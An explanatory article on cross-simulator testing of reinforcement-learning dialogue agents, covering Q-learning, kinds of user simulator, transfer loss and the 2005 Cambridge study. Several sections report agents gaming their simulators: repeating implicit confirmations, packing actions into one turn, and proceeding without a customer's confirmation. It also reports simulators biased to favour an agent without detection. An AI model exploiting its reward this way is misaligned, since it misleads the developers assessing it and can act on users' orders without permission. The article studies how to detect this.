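# Cross-simulator testing and dialogue agents overfitted to one user simulator

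## How does an agent learn from a simulated user?

Cross-simulator testing is a way to evaluate dialogue agents, which are programs that converse with people to help with tasks such as booking a flight, finding a restaurant or writing. Developers often train an agent by having it talk to a user simulator, a program that plays the user, and then measure its success in further conversations with the same simulator. The agent can score well by exploiting habits of the simulator that people don't share. A cross-simulator test pairs the agent with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. If the agent does badly, it may have overfitted, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of one simulator rather than a skill that carries over to other users.

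### A conversation as a decision problem

Much of the research concerns task-oriented dialogue, in which the user has a specific goal that the conversation either meets or doesn't. In a typical example from *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019), the user wants to find a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of town, book a table for five at 12:15 on Monday, and get the reference number. The agent never sees this goal. It has to get the details from the user, search a database and make the booking.

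Four terms describe the agent's side of such a conversation. The state is what the agent has on record about the conversation so far. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, use the example of a flight-booking system in which the agent must fill four blanks, called slots: origin, destination, date and time of departure. If each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible states. An action is the agent's next move, such as asking for a slot or presenting a search result; Shi and colleagues allowed their agents six. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Shi and colleagues used +1 for a completed task, −1 for a failed one and −0.1 for each additional turn. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert put dialogue design into this form in *A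 stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). It is known as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

Nobody can write down the best action for every state in advance, since a question that looks wasteful now may prevent a misunderstanding five turns later. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Q-learning, one of its simplest algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. After every exchange it corrects the estimate:

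Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state after the user's reply, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. For example, if the estimate for "ask for the date" is 10, the reward is −1, and the highest estimate in the next state is 14, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 14) = 10.3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one so that it can discover actions that work better.

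Language-model assistants learn in the same way, but with larger inputs and actions. In the experiments in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the assistant's input is the full text of the conversation so far, and its action is a whole written reply. Two other language models grade the finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the reward. The graders receive the simulated user's intent, such as rewriting a text concisely, but the assistant does not.

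### Why a program takes the user's place

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a large number of conversations. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues estimated that training takes more than ten thousand dialogues, when a recorded corpus typically held about a thousand. Their agent, which recommended bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town, trained on 60,000 simulated conversations. It earned 20 points for success and lost one point per turn, and its score levelled off after roughly 25,000 conversations at about 14 points, equivalent to succeeding in six turns. They then tested the trained agent with 40 people, who held 160 conversations with it. Training with people instead would have meant repeating that study more than 150 times to reach 25,000 conversations. The agent also starts from a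 random policy, so the first few thousand callers would have met a system that behaved aimlessly. Developers also train more than once, and Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that every new setting of the learning algorithm would require a new set of users.

Recordings of old conversations seem to be a cheaper source of training data, but they are limited in size and only show how people responded to what the old system did. If that system always confirmed a city outright ("Your destination is New York, is that correct?"), the recordings contain no example of how callers react when the agent includes the city in its next question instead ("And on what date do you want to go to New York?"). An agent that copies the recordings can learn what the old system usually did, which may not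 be what it should have done.

Unlike a fixed corpus, a simulator can respond to whatever the agent says. It predicts what a user would say at any point in a conversation, including points that no recorded conversation reached, and it can do so any number of times. However, these predictions are extrapolations, because the simulator has only the information about people that its designers or training data supplied. The agent will rely on the simulator most when it tries something new.

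An agent trained with a simulated user can work with real people. In the 2007 study, people got a correct recommendation in 145 of the 160 conversations, although the agent had learned from a simulator whose parameters the researchers had set by hand. Schatzmann and colleagues did not conclude that the policy was the best available, and proposed retraining it with a simulator fitted to the new recordings.

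### The kinds of simulator

Most of the earlier simulators use dialogue acts, a shorthand for what a turn does. For example, inform(drinks = beer) states a wish, and request(phone) asks for a phone number. With dialogue acts, the simulator doesn't have to handle the variety of spoken language.

The first statistical simulators were frequency models. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a bigram model, which estimates from a corpus how often each user act follows each system act, P(user act | last system act), and samples the reply from those probabilities. The model needs no knowledge of the task, but it ignores everything before the last system act. In an example from the survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, a simulated caller who has just named New York as the place of departure is asked for a destination and answers, "I'm going to New York." Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini later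 restricted the model to sensible pairs of question and answer, but it still ignored earlier turns. Other researchers gave the simulated user a fixed goal, either by mapping out every possible conversation path in advance or by making the probabilities depend on the user's goal and memory.

The agenda-based simulator of 2007 became the standard tool. It represents the user as a goal and an agenda. The goal has constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts still to come, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more acts off the top and utters them, and whatever the agent says can lead it to add new ones. In the published example, the agent mishears the request for a beer bar as one for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator adds a correction to the stack,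 with the price below it. It then utters only the correction, "No, beer please!", and mentions the price a turn later.

The simulator takes a random number of acts off the agenda at once, which is why *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects to classing the method as purely rule-based. But developers usually write the rules and set the probabilities by hand. In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) stress another strength of the method, that the simulated user can pursue its goal even while the untrained agent is still acting at random. *ARGUS* (2026), a new agenda-driven framework, shows that the approach is still in use.

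Neural simulators learn the user's behaviour from a corpus. An early one, described by El Asri, He and Suleman in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), is a network that reads the dialogue history and outputs the user's next acts. The simulator of Kreyssig and colleagues writes the user's actual words. Each turn, it records what the agent has just done, which requests are still open, which details the agent has got wrong and which constraints the user has. One recurrent network summarises the records from all turns so far, and another writes the reply word by word, with some randomness so that the same situation does not always produce the same sentence. The simulator was trained on only 1,609 restaurant dialogues. In an invented example, if the agent reports that there is no Eritrean restaurant in the south, the goal changes and the simulator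 might write "is there anything spanish in the south".

A role-playing simulator needs no such corpus, because the developer prompts a general language model with an intent and instructions. The instructions used by Suh and colleagues include "You are role-playing as a human USER". An invented but typical turn would be "Thank you, this is a great start! Could you make the second paragraph more concise while keeping the friendly tone?", though few people type like that. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants do so even less well.

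They proposed fine-tuned simulators instead, which are language models trained further to produce the user's side of a conversation. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A user turn in this style might read "shorter. and less formal". Changing the simulator can considerably change the same agent's score. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when Naous and colleagues used their fine-tuned simulator as the user. A user that was more awkward but no more realistic could also have lowered the score, so the claim that their simulator is more realistic rests on their separate comparisons with human behaviour.

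### The user as the environment

In the Q-learning formula the user never appears by name. The user's whole influence runs through s′, the state that follows the agent's action, and often through r as well. Reinforcement learning calls whatever produces these two things the environment. For a dialogue agent,

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(u | s, a),

where the sum runs over all replies u that lead from s to s′. The simulator supplies the probabilities on the right. Suh and colleagues accordingly describe the user as the environment's transition function. Put in another simulator, and the best policy may change although the task, the database and the scale of rewards are the same as before.

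In the earlier example of two ways to confirm a city, suppose the simulator corrects every misheard detail at once and without confusion. With four slots and one point off per turn, an agent that confirms details only in passing, never outright, saves four points per call. That is the right policy for the simulator, but Schatzmann and colleagues note in their survey that when a real caller's details are wrongly confirmed in passing, the error can be difficult and slow to repair. The agent cannot discover this because nothing in its experience contradicts the simulator.

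*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) warns chiefly about simulators learned from data, because an agent can easily pick up their errors and loopholes and turn failed dialogues into recorded successes. Li, Lipton and colleagues' own agenda-based simulator, for booking cinema tickets, uses rules to check at the end whether the agent has booked the right film, and they considered such rules a safe way to train. But hand-written rules also leave things out, and these omissions affect what the agent encounters in training as much as mistakes do.

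Simulators built on language models make different errors. Those that role-play users tend to be predictable, so an agent sees only a small part of the range of conversations it would have with people. Fine-tuned simulators imitate people best in conversations like those they were trained on. Suh and colleagues caution that as the agent's policy changes during training, the agent can steer towards conversations unlike any in that data, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the agent can exploit them.

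### Matched and cross-simulator tests

A matched test measures an agent's score in new conversations with the simulator it trained on. The simulated user has new goals, so the agent may have to find a Chinese restaurant in a part of town that never came up in training, but the user pursues those goals the same way as in training. In most of machine learning, fresh test examples are the standard guard against overfitting. Here they can detect that an agent has memorised goals, but not that it has adapted to the simulator's behaviour.

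Matched testing was normal practice when Schatzmann and colleagues surveyed the field in 2006. Researchers typically fitted the test simulator to a held-out part of the corpus, but it was still the same type of model as the training simulator, with the same gaps. Schatzmann and colleagues called the method questionable because it cannot detect a strategy that merely fits one type of simulated user.

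A cross-simulator test takes an agent trained with simulator A and tests it, unchanged, with simulator B. Older papers call this cross-model evaluation, after the Cambridge study that proposed it in 2005. The raw drop is the agent's score with A, called its matched score, minus its score with B. Researchers who have several simulators can train an agent with each one and test every agent with every simulator. Shi and colleagues did this with six simulators, running 200 conversations for each of the 36 pairings. The results form a cross-simulator table, with the matched tests on the diagonal.

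Every simulator in such a table was used to train one of the agents, whereas a held-out simulator is used only for testing. Suh and colleagues held out a second fine-tuned model, built from WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. How demanding the test is depends on how much B actually differs from A. Three of the six simulators used by Shi and colleagues follow the same agenda and differ only in how they word the user's acts. An agent trained on one of these three could exploit the agenda's rules and perform just as well on the other two.

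## How does an agent overfit to one simulator, and how is this measured?

Let J(p; u) be the expected total reward of policy p with user u, who may be a simulator or a person. If a conversation has T turns and turn t brings the reward r_t, then

J(p; u) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where the expectation runs over the user's goals, the user's replies and any random choices in the policy. Training with simulator A searches for

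p_A = argmax_p J(p; A),

the policy with the highest expected reward among all those the agent could adopt. User B doesn't appear in this formula. Training will therefore accept a change that gains a tenth of a point with A even if it costs ten points with B. As long as goals and rewards stay the same, any gap between J(p; A) and J(p; B) comes from differences in how A and B reply.

### Why a policy fails with another user

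A policy that does well with simulator A can do badly with simulator B because it exploits replies that no other user would give, because it was not trained on the states that B's behaviour leads to, or because it has adapted to A's wording.

Exploitation is a familiar problem in robotics. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) warns that a learning algorithm will use any flaw in the simulated physics that raises its score. In dialogue, the flaw is often that the simulated user is too patient or too capable. *ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolkit for building dialogue agents, notes that a simulated user copes well when the agent packs many actions into one turn, but a person is overloaded. The agent earns a higher reward by packing actions together because it uses fewer turns.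 The policy that exploited implicit confirmation in the 2005 Cambridge study is another example.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that a language-model agent learned such a habit. They trained it on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with a simulated customer who stated every detail clearly. The reward depended only on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. They then replaced some of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. When this removed the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. The trained agent went ahead in 78%. Such a cooperative customer probably had little reason to refuse, so checking the answer would have added almost nothing to the agent's reward. If a real person's inaudible reply were "no, wait", the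 same habit would lead the agent to change an order without permission.

Unfamiliar states are a different problem, because the agent earns no reward in them during training. If A never simulates a change of mind, the agent never reaches the state that follows one, so training never corrects what it would do there. Shi and colleagues found a case of this in their restaurant experiments. Their agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was available. The simulators they trained on a corpus had no such rule and asked less often, since they mostly followed the main paths in the data. Agents trained with these corpus-based simulators had less practice with the question and did worse with people. Some people also asked about restaurants outside their assigned goal.

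Wording matters when the policy has access to the user's text. In the same experiments, the agent's state included counts of each word in the user's last utterance, so its actions could depend on particular words. One simulator expressed its dialogue acts through hand-written templates and used 180 different words. Another followed the same agenda but retrieved its sentences from a corpus and used 383. The agent trained with the template simulator almost always succeeded with it, but failed in nearly half of its conversations with the retrieval simulator. The agent trained with the retrieval simulator had no trouble with the template simulator.

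The right fix depends on the cause. More varied wording would have helped the agent trained only on templates, but it wouldn't stop an agent from skipping confirmation with a customer who always agrees. Zhu and colleagues recommend tracking the number of actions per turn and how often the agent picks each kind of action, such as requesting a detail, because sudden shifts can be a sign that it is exploiting the simulator.

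### Predictable users and long training

Suppose a trick works only if the user responds in a particular way five times in a row. If each of those responses has a 95% chance of occurring, the trick succeeds 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If each has a 60% chance, it succeeds 8% of the time. Tricks that take many steps therefore work far more often on a near-deterministic user than on a variable one.

A predictable user also exposes the agent to fewer situations. If the agent always responds to the same history in the same way, a five-turn conversation can take 3⁵ = 243 paths when the user has three plausible replies at every turn, but only one path when the user has one. Role-playing simulators come close to giving only one reply per turn, whereas people, as Suh and colleagues note, rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports exploitation with a simulator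 run at low temperature, which makes a language model's replies less random.

Long training adds to the problem because an agent tends to first learn behavior that helps any user, such as asking for a missing date and searching the database before answering. After that, the remaining ways to raise J(p; A) are more likely to be specific to A. The matched score can keep rising throughout, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. Muratore and colleagues built a stopping rule that estimates how far the policy has overfitted to its training simulators and ends training when the estimate is low enough.

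The effect of longer training isn't uniform, though. In an exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the simulated user and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the tasks, each agent had the advantage on the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. If overfitting grew steadily with training, this advantage should have increased, but after eight passes it had disappeared. However, they trained each agent only once, and repeated evaluations of the same agent had standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points, so both the early advantage and its disappearance could be chance.

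### A worked example

A hypothetical booking agent needs four details from the user. It loses 1 point per turn and gains 20 for a completed booking. Its policy can be to ask for all four details at once or one by one. User A answers everything asked. User B also answers single questions, but hangs up half the time when asked for all four at once.

Asking for everything at once takes one turn, so it earns 20 − 1 = 19 with A. With B it earns ½ × 19 + ½ × (−1) = 9. Asking one by one takes four turns and earns 20 − 4 = 16 with either user.

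| Policy | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| All at once (learned from A) | 19 | 9 |
| One by one (learned from B) | 16 | 16 |

An agent trained with A learns to ask for everything at once. Its raw drop on B is 19 − 9 = 10. But B is also a harder user, since even the agent trained with B earns only 16. That accounts for 3 of the 10 points. The other 7 are the transfer loss, the amount by which the agent trained with A falls short of the agent trained with B when both talk to B. In symbols,

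J(p_A; A) − J(p_A; B) = [J(p_A; A) − J(p_B; B)] + [J(p_B; B) − J(p_A; B)],

or 10 = 3 + 7. The left side is the raw drop, the first bracket is the difference in difficulty and the second is the transfer loss.

A matched test with A gives 19 no matter how many new cities and dates the testers try, because A never hangs up. The raw drop can also mislead. The agent trained with B earns 16 with both users, so its raw drop is zero, but it has a transfer loss of 3 on A because it asks four questions when one would be enough.

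Which policy is better for real callers depends on how many of them resemble B. If a share q of callers behave like B and the rest like A, asking for everything at once earns 19 − 10q on average, which is more than 16 when q is below 0.3. A transfer loss of 7 on B therefore proves that the agent has adapted to A, but not that its policy is wrong for real callers. Real callers do vary in this way. Shi and colleagues observed that some people gave all their details in one turn, while others gave them only as needed.

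The example also shows why a matched score tends to be too optimistic. Suppose a developer picks A or B by the toss of a coin, trains an agent with that user and reports the matched score. The report will be 19 or 16, which averages 17.5. But no policy averages more than 16 across the two users, since asking for everything at once averages 14. Muratore and colleagues give the general result for simulators drawn at random from some distribution:

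E[max_p J(p; u)] ≥ max_p E[J(p; u)].

The policy that is best on average can be chosen on every draw, so the highest score on each draw is at least as high as that policy's score. The expected overestimate also provably never grows as training covers more simulators. The proof assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the training simulators, but people may behave in ways that no simulator in the collection does.

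### Reading a cross-simulator table

Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with each of three simulators, then measured each agent's success rate with all three. One simulator was agenda-based. The other two, TUS and GenTUS, were neural. TUS produces dialogue acts, and GenTUS produces both acts and sentences.

| Tested with | Agent trained with agenda-based | Agent trained with TUS | Agent trained with GenTUS |
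|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| TUS | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GenTUS | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The safe comparison is between agents on the same test simulator, which in this table means reading along a row. The agent trained with the agenda-based simulator scores 0.37 lower when tested on GenTUS, but the agent trained with GenTUS reaches only 0.63 there. Only 0.07 of the drop is therefore transfer loss, and the other 0.30 reflects how hard GenTUS is. The agent trained with GenTUS scores 0.26 higher on the agenda-based simulator than on GenTUS, but it is still 0.04 behind the agent trained on the agenda-based simulator.

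In the worked example, the transfer loss can't be negative because each agent has found the best policy for its own user. Real training often doesn't find the best policy. When tested with TUS, the agent trained with GenTUS beats the agent trained with TUS by 0.07, so training with GenTUS apparently worked better even for this test. Zhu and colleagues report no error ranges for this table, and gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

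One can also reduce the whole table to a single number, the average proportional loss (D − O)/D, where D is the mean score on the diagonal and O is the mean score elsewhere. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this for pairs of game-playing agents that learn together. The experimenters repeat the training several times, then pair the first player from one run with the second player from another. For the three dialogue simulators, the loss is (0.783 − 0.747)/0.783, or about 5%. Differences in difficulty cancel out of D − O, because every simulator is used equally often for training and for testing. But individual transfer losses range from −0.07 to 0.08, which the average doesn't show. In the games, the experimenters found no such loss where the players didn't need to coordinate.

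In an experiment by Bao and colleagues, nearly all of the drop in success came from the harder test conditions. Their agent succeeded in 53.9% of the retail tasks with the clear customer it had trained with, and in 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being inaudible, a raw drop of 12.7 points. An agent trained with the inaudible sentences reached only 39.2% under the same conditions, so the transfer loss is −2.0 points. The first agent did worse because information was missing, and training with such customers didn't make up for it.

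The same experiment shows how a small raw drop can make a weak agent look better than it is. An agent trained with a 20% chance of inaudible sentences lost just 4.9 points between the clear customer and the least audible one, falling from 45.1% to 40.2%. But it scored lower with both customers than the agent trained with the clear customer.

### Building the table

To isolate the effect of the training simulator, Suh and colleagues gave all their agents the same starting model, training algorithm, graders and grading instructions, and tested them on one fixed set of intents held out of training. They compared agents only on the same test simulator, because agents get higher grades with cooperative role-playing users than with fine-tuned users who withhold information.

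If the same judge is used in training and testing, an agent can learn what that judge rewards, such as long answers with headings, which will raise its score with every simulator. Suh and colleagues used different judges for a separate benchmark of real tasks for this reason, but their cross-simulator table uses the reward from training. Regrading the test conversations with a judge not used in training would show whether the agents' ranking depends on the judge.

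Measured success rates vary by chance with the conversations, the choice of tasks and the training run. With 200 conversations and a success rate of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points. Shi and colleagues warn that a single test simulator can rank agents in the wrong order. In their example, one simulator gave two agents success rates of 0.975 and 0.965, but their averages over all six simulators were 0.616 and 0.882. The first agent's lead on the single simulator equals two conversations in 200, so that simulator had failed to separate the agents. Because their averages differ so much, this is still a good reason not to rely on that simulator alone.

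Bao and colleagues account for differences in task difficulty by pairing results. For each task, they subtract one agent's success rate from the other's, then average the differences d over all n tasks. The standard error is sd(d)/√n. Pairing removes the variation caused by some tasks being hard for both agents, but not the variation between training runs, which can be large. Three runs with identical settings on a set of booking tasks ended at 69.1%, 71.8% and 75.2%, a spread of 6.1 points. Several of the apparent advantages in their study were about 3 points. One training run per simulator is therefore too few to establish a modest transfer loss, however many conversations the testers run. A convincing table of results needs several runs with different random seeds, and confidence intervals that include the variation between them.

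The summary should give the average, the spread and the worst case together. In the table from Zhu and colleagues, the agents trained with the agenda-based simulator, TUS and GenTUS have average scores of 0.73, 0.75 and 0.79 respectively. The gaps between their best and worst scores are 0.37, 0.28 and 0.26, and their worst scores are 0.56, 0.59 and 0.63. The agent trained with GenTUS does best on all three measures, but the measures can disagree. A uniformly poor agent has a small spread, and an agent with a good average may still fail nearly every time with one kind of user.

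Leaving the matched scores out of the averages would give each agent a different set of tests. The average for the agent trained with GenTUS would rise to 0.875 because it would exclude GenTUS, the hardest of the three simulators. Testing every agent on a held-out simulator, which none of them trained with, avoids this problem. This works only if developers don't also use the held-out scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep.

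### Simulators with shared parts

We can extend the worked example with a user A′ built on the same language model as A. A′ makes more spelling mistakes but, like A, answers everything it is asked. The agent that asks for all four details at once earns 19 with both, so its transfer loss on A′ is zero. The two simulators share the unrealistic trait that the agent exploits, so testing on one can't reveal that the agent overfitted to the other.

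Testing on several related simulators also distorts average scores. Shi and colleagues used a corpus-based simulator to train the agent that scored 0.616 overall, and an agenda-based simulator to train the one that scored 0.882. The two agents score almost the same on the three corpus-based test simulators, averaging 0.935 and 0.922. The whole gap comes from the three agenda-based ones, where they average 0.297 and 0.842. Because those three simulators follow the same agenda, they are closer to one test counted three times than to three separate tests. If the test had included only one of them, the gap in overall scores would have been much smaller.

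Sharing a language model or a training corpus across simulators limits what cross-simulator testing can measure. Suh and colleagues built both their role-playing and their fine-tuned simulators on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their held-out simulator also learned from WildChat, so it can test whether an agent copes with a different period and different assistants, but not how the agent would do with kinds of people who never contributed to WildChat.

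Standard checks of simulator quality may not catch a shared bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users replay real work sessions, and told some of them to favour a chosen agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing evaluation suites they tried detected the favouritism. A simulator that prefers the style of its own underlying model could distort results in the same way without any instruction, making the favoured agent look more skilled. Zhou and colleagues' own method did detect the favouritism, by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with one derived from real users' reactions. But a single language model labelled both the simulated and the real users' reactions, so an error in its labels could affect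 both rankings in the same way.

A cross-simulator table should therefore state which language model, corpus and judge each simulator uses. Closely related simulators are still useful for finding faults. When an agent fails after only the wording changes, as the one trained on templates did, the cause is clear because nothing else changed. Success with a closely related simulator is much weaker evidence, since the agent may still depend on something the two simulators share.

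## What did the first cross-simulator test find?

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues at Cambridge University ran the first cross-simulator test in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005). At the time, agents were normally tested with the same simulator they were trained with, and the researchers asked whether policies that passed such tests were optimal or merely fitted to that simulator. They trained an agent with each of three published simulators, kept everything else the same, and then tested every agent with all three.

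### Three simulators from one corpus

The simulators learned from COMMUNICATOR, a corpus of 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four travel-booking systems. AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and SRI each supplied one system with a handcrafted policy. The systems led nearly all the conversations by asking questions. Annotators reduced each utterance to dialogue acts. The simulators learned from the speech recogniser's output rather than from what people actually said, so their replies already include typical recognition errors.

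The frequency model from 1997, here called the Bigram simulator, chooses the user's reply based only on the last system act. System turns often contain several acts, such as an apology followed by a question, and the corpus was too small to estimate replies to every combination. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) describes a workaround in which each act in the system's turn triggers one user act.

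The Levin simulator allows only sensible replies to each system act. If the agent requests slot x, the simulator needs two sets of probabilities,

P(user gives x | request x) and P(user gives n further details | request x),

which together determine how cooperative and how talkative the simulated user is. The Pietquin simulator extends the Levin simulator by making these probabilities depend on the user's goal and memory. The corpus had too few conversations to cover every possible goal, so the Cambridge version looks only at a few properties, such as whether the goal includes x and whether the user has already mentioned it. In all three simulators, a goal drawn at random at the start supplies the actual cities and dates, so even the Bigram user names the same destination each time.

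The companion study by Schatzmann and colleagues compared the simulators' replies with those of real callers in conversations held out of training. It measured precision, the share of simulated acts that the real caller also produced at that point, and recall, the share of the caller's acts that the simulator predicted.

| Simulator | What the reply depends on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
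| Bigram | Last system act | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Levin | Last system act, sensible replies only | 38.0% | 31.6% |
| Pietquin | Last system act, goal and memory | 40.2% | 33.4% |

The Bigram simulator is therefore the worst of the three by a measure independent of the policies trained on it. The other two score similarly, as expected, since one extends the other.

### The agent's task

The task was the flight booking from the earlier example, with four slots that are each unknown, known or confirmed, giving 81 states. In a single turn the agent could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or ignore each slot. That makes 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible turns, excluding the one that ignores all four slots, and hanging up brings the number of actions to 256.

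Three rules cut the number of state-action pairs from 81 × 256 = 20,736 to 1,296. The agent could not confirm an unknown slot, request a known one, or mention a confirmed one again. It therefore had two options for an unknown slot, three for a known slot and one for a confirmed slot, which gives (2 + 3 + 1)⁴ = 1,296 pairs. The agent still had to learn when to confirm, whether to confirm explicitly or implicitly, and how many slots to handle at once.

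An agent lost one point per turn and earned 20 for a booking with all four slots filled and confirmed. Partial bookings earned nothing, because the researchers didn't want to use the reward to hint at how to do the task. The penalty was the same for a turn with four questions as for a turn with one. The agents trained with Q-learning for 100,000 cycles, with a discount factor of 0.9. Runs of a million cycles produced the same policies, so a lack of training does not explain the results below.

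### All three agents passed the matched test

For evaluation, Schatzmann and colleagues used a scoring rule that also rewards partial success. A conversation earns 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 for each confirmed slot, and loses one point per system action. *Learning More Effective Dialogue Strategies Using Limited Dialogue Move Features* (Frampton and Lemon, 2006) used the same rule and put the maximum at 197, which is 200 points minus one each for asking, confirming and offering the flight.

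The researchers used the recorded conversations for comparison. Many of these went on to cover hotels and rental cars, and the extra length would have lowered the handcrafted systems' scores, so the researchers cut each recording at the first flight offer. They also left out conversations about trips with several legs, which reduced the corpus to 643 conversations.

Each trained agent then held 100 conversations with its own simulator, and all three scored higher than every handcrafted system. The agent trained with the Bigram simulator averaged 129.9 points, 20% more than the 108.2 of the best handcrafted system, BBN's. The agents trained with the Levin and Pietquin simulators scored higher still. The BBN system's score came from conversations with people, so the comparison mixed a change of policy with a change of user. By the standards of the time, though, any of the three results would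 have counted as a success.

The agents' estimates of future reward fit this pattern. At the start of a conversation, the highest Q-value was 9.01 for the agent trained with the Pietquin simulator, 7.43 for Levin and 4.64 for Bigram. With these rewards and this discount, a booking is worth 9.03 if completed in five turns and 7.12 if completed in six, while 4.64 falls between the values for seven and eight turns. The researchers took this as confirmation that better simulators lead to more efficient policies. However, each estimate describes an agent with its own simulator, so slower bookings could also result from a more difficult simulated user.

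### One agent failed the cross-simulator test

With the Bigram simulator as the user, all three agents scored about the same, with no statistically significant differences. The Bigram-trained agent handled this user as well as the others did, so its lower matched score reflected a user that was harder for all three.

The same agent did far worse with the Levin or Pietquin simulator as the user. It averaged 62.9 points with the Pietquin simulator, less than half its matched score and well below the good handcrafted systems. The paper reports standard errors of ±6.0 for the matched score and ±14.3 for the cross-simulator score, but its stated confidence of 99.9% fits only if these are 95% intervals. Either way, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

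The raw drop is 129.9 − 62.9 = 67.0 points. The transfer loss is larger, because the agent trained with the Pietquin simulator scored more than 129.9 with it. No conversation can score above 197, so the transfer loss is between 67 and 134 points. The Pietquin user was easier than the Bigram user for an agent with a suitable policy, so the drop here did not come from a harder user, although much of the drop in many other tables did.

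By contrast, agents trained with the Levin and Pietquin simulators performed about as well on the Bigram simulator as the agent trained with it. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues report that the pattern held when they repeated the test on a larger dataset.

### The implicit-confirmation exploit

Schatzmann and colleagues found the cause by inspecting the policies. In many states, the Bigram-trained agent did nothing but confirm details implicitly. It repeated a detail it had already heard, without asking for a new one or for a yes-or-no answer. An invented example is "So, you're going to New York."

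The habit comes from how the Bigram simulator counts replies. In the recordings, a system might implicitly confirm a detail while asking a question, such as by asking for the date of the trip to New York, and the caller answers the question. But the simulator estimates a separate set of replies for each act in the turn, so it also counts the answer as a reply to the implicit confirmation. The corpus therefore seems to show that people respond when a system merely repeats a detail.

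During training, the agent tried the implicit confirmation without the question. The simulated user replied anyway and the booking continued, so the agent had no reason to learn to ask a question as well.

The Levin and Pietquin simulators reply to an implicit confirmation much less often, especially when the detail is correct. With them, the agent would repeat the destination and get no response. Its state recorded only the status of the four slots, so a missing reply left it unchanged. Because the policy depended only on the state, the agent would pick the same action again, and each repetition lowered the score by another point. For scale, a conversation that fills all four slots but confirms none of them scores 63 after 37 system turns.

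Real callers would probably have left the agent waiting too. Schatzmann and colleagues note in the companion study that people in the recordings very often said nothing after an implicit confirmation or an apology. So the drop in the cross-simulator test exposed a fault that matters outside the simulators, though not every disagreement between two simulated users reveals such a fault.

A richer state can help an agent escape such loops. Frampton and Lemon gave one agent only the slot status, and it kept repeating its question when the user's reply filled no slot. Once the state also included the last act of the user and of the system, the agent learned to offer help after a reply it couldn't interpret, and its average reward rose from 51.5 to 55.6. But an agent has to encounter silence in training to learn how to respond to it, and the Bigram simulator gave it little chance to do so.

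### Does a better simulator produce a better policy?

Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy learned with a good simulator generalises well to other simulators, and that developing realistic simulators should be a high priority. The evidence for good generalisation is weaker than the evidence for the failure. The Pietquin simulator is an extension of the Levin simulator, so success on one is little evidence that an agent trained on the other generalises. The only clearly different simulator these agents were tested on was the Bigram simulator, which replies even when the agent has asked nothing. An agent that asks proper questions and requests explicit confirmation would be unlikely to do badly with it.

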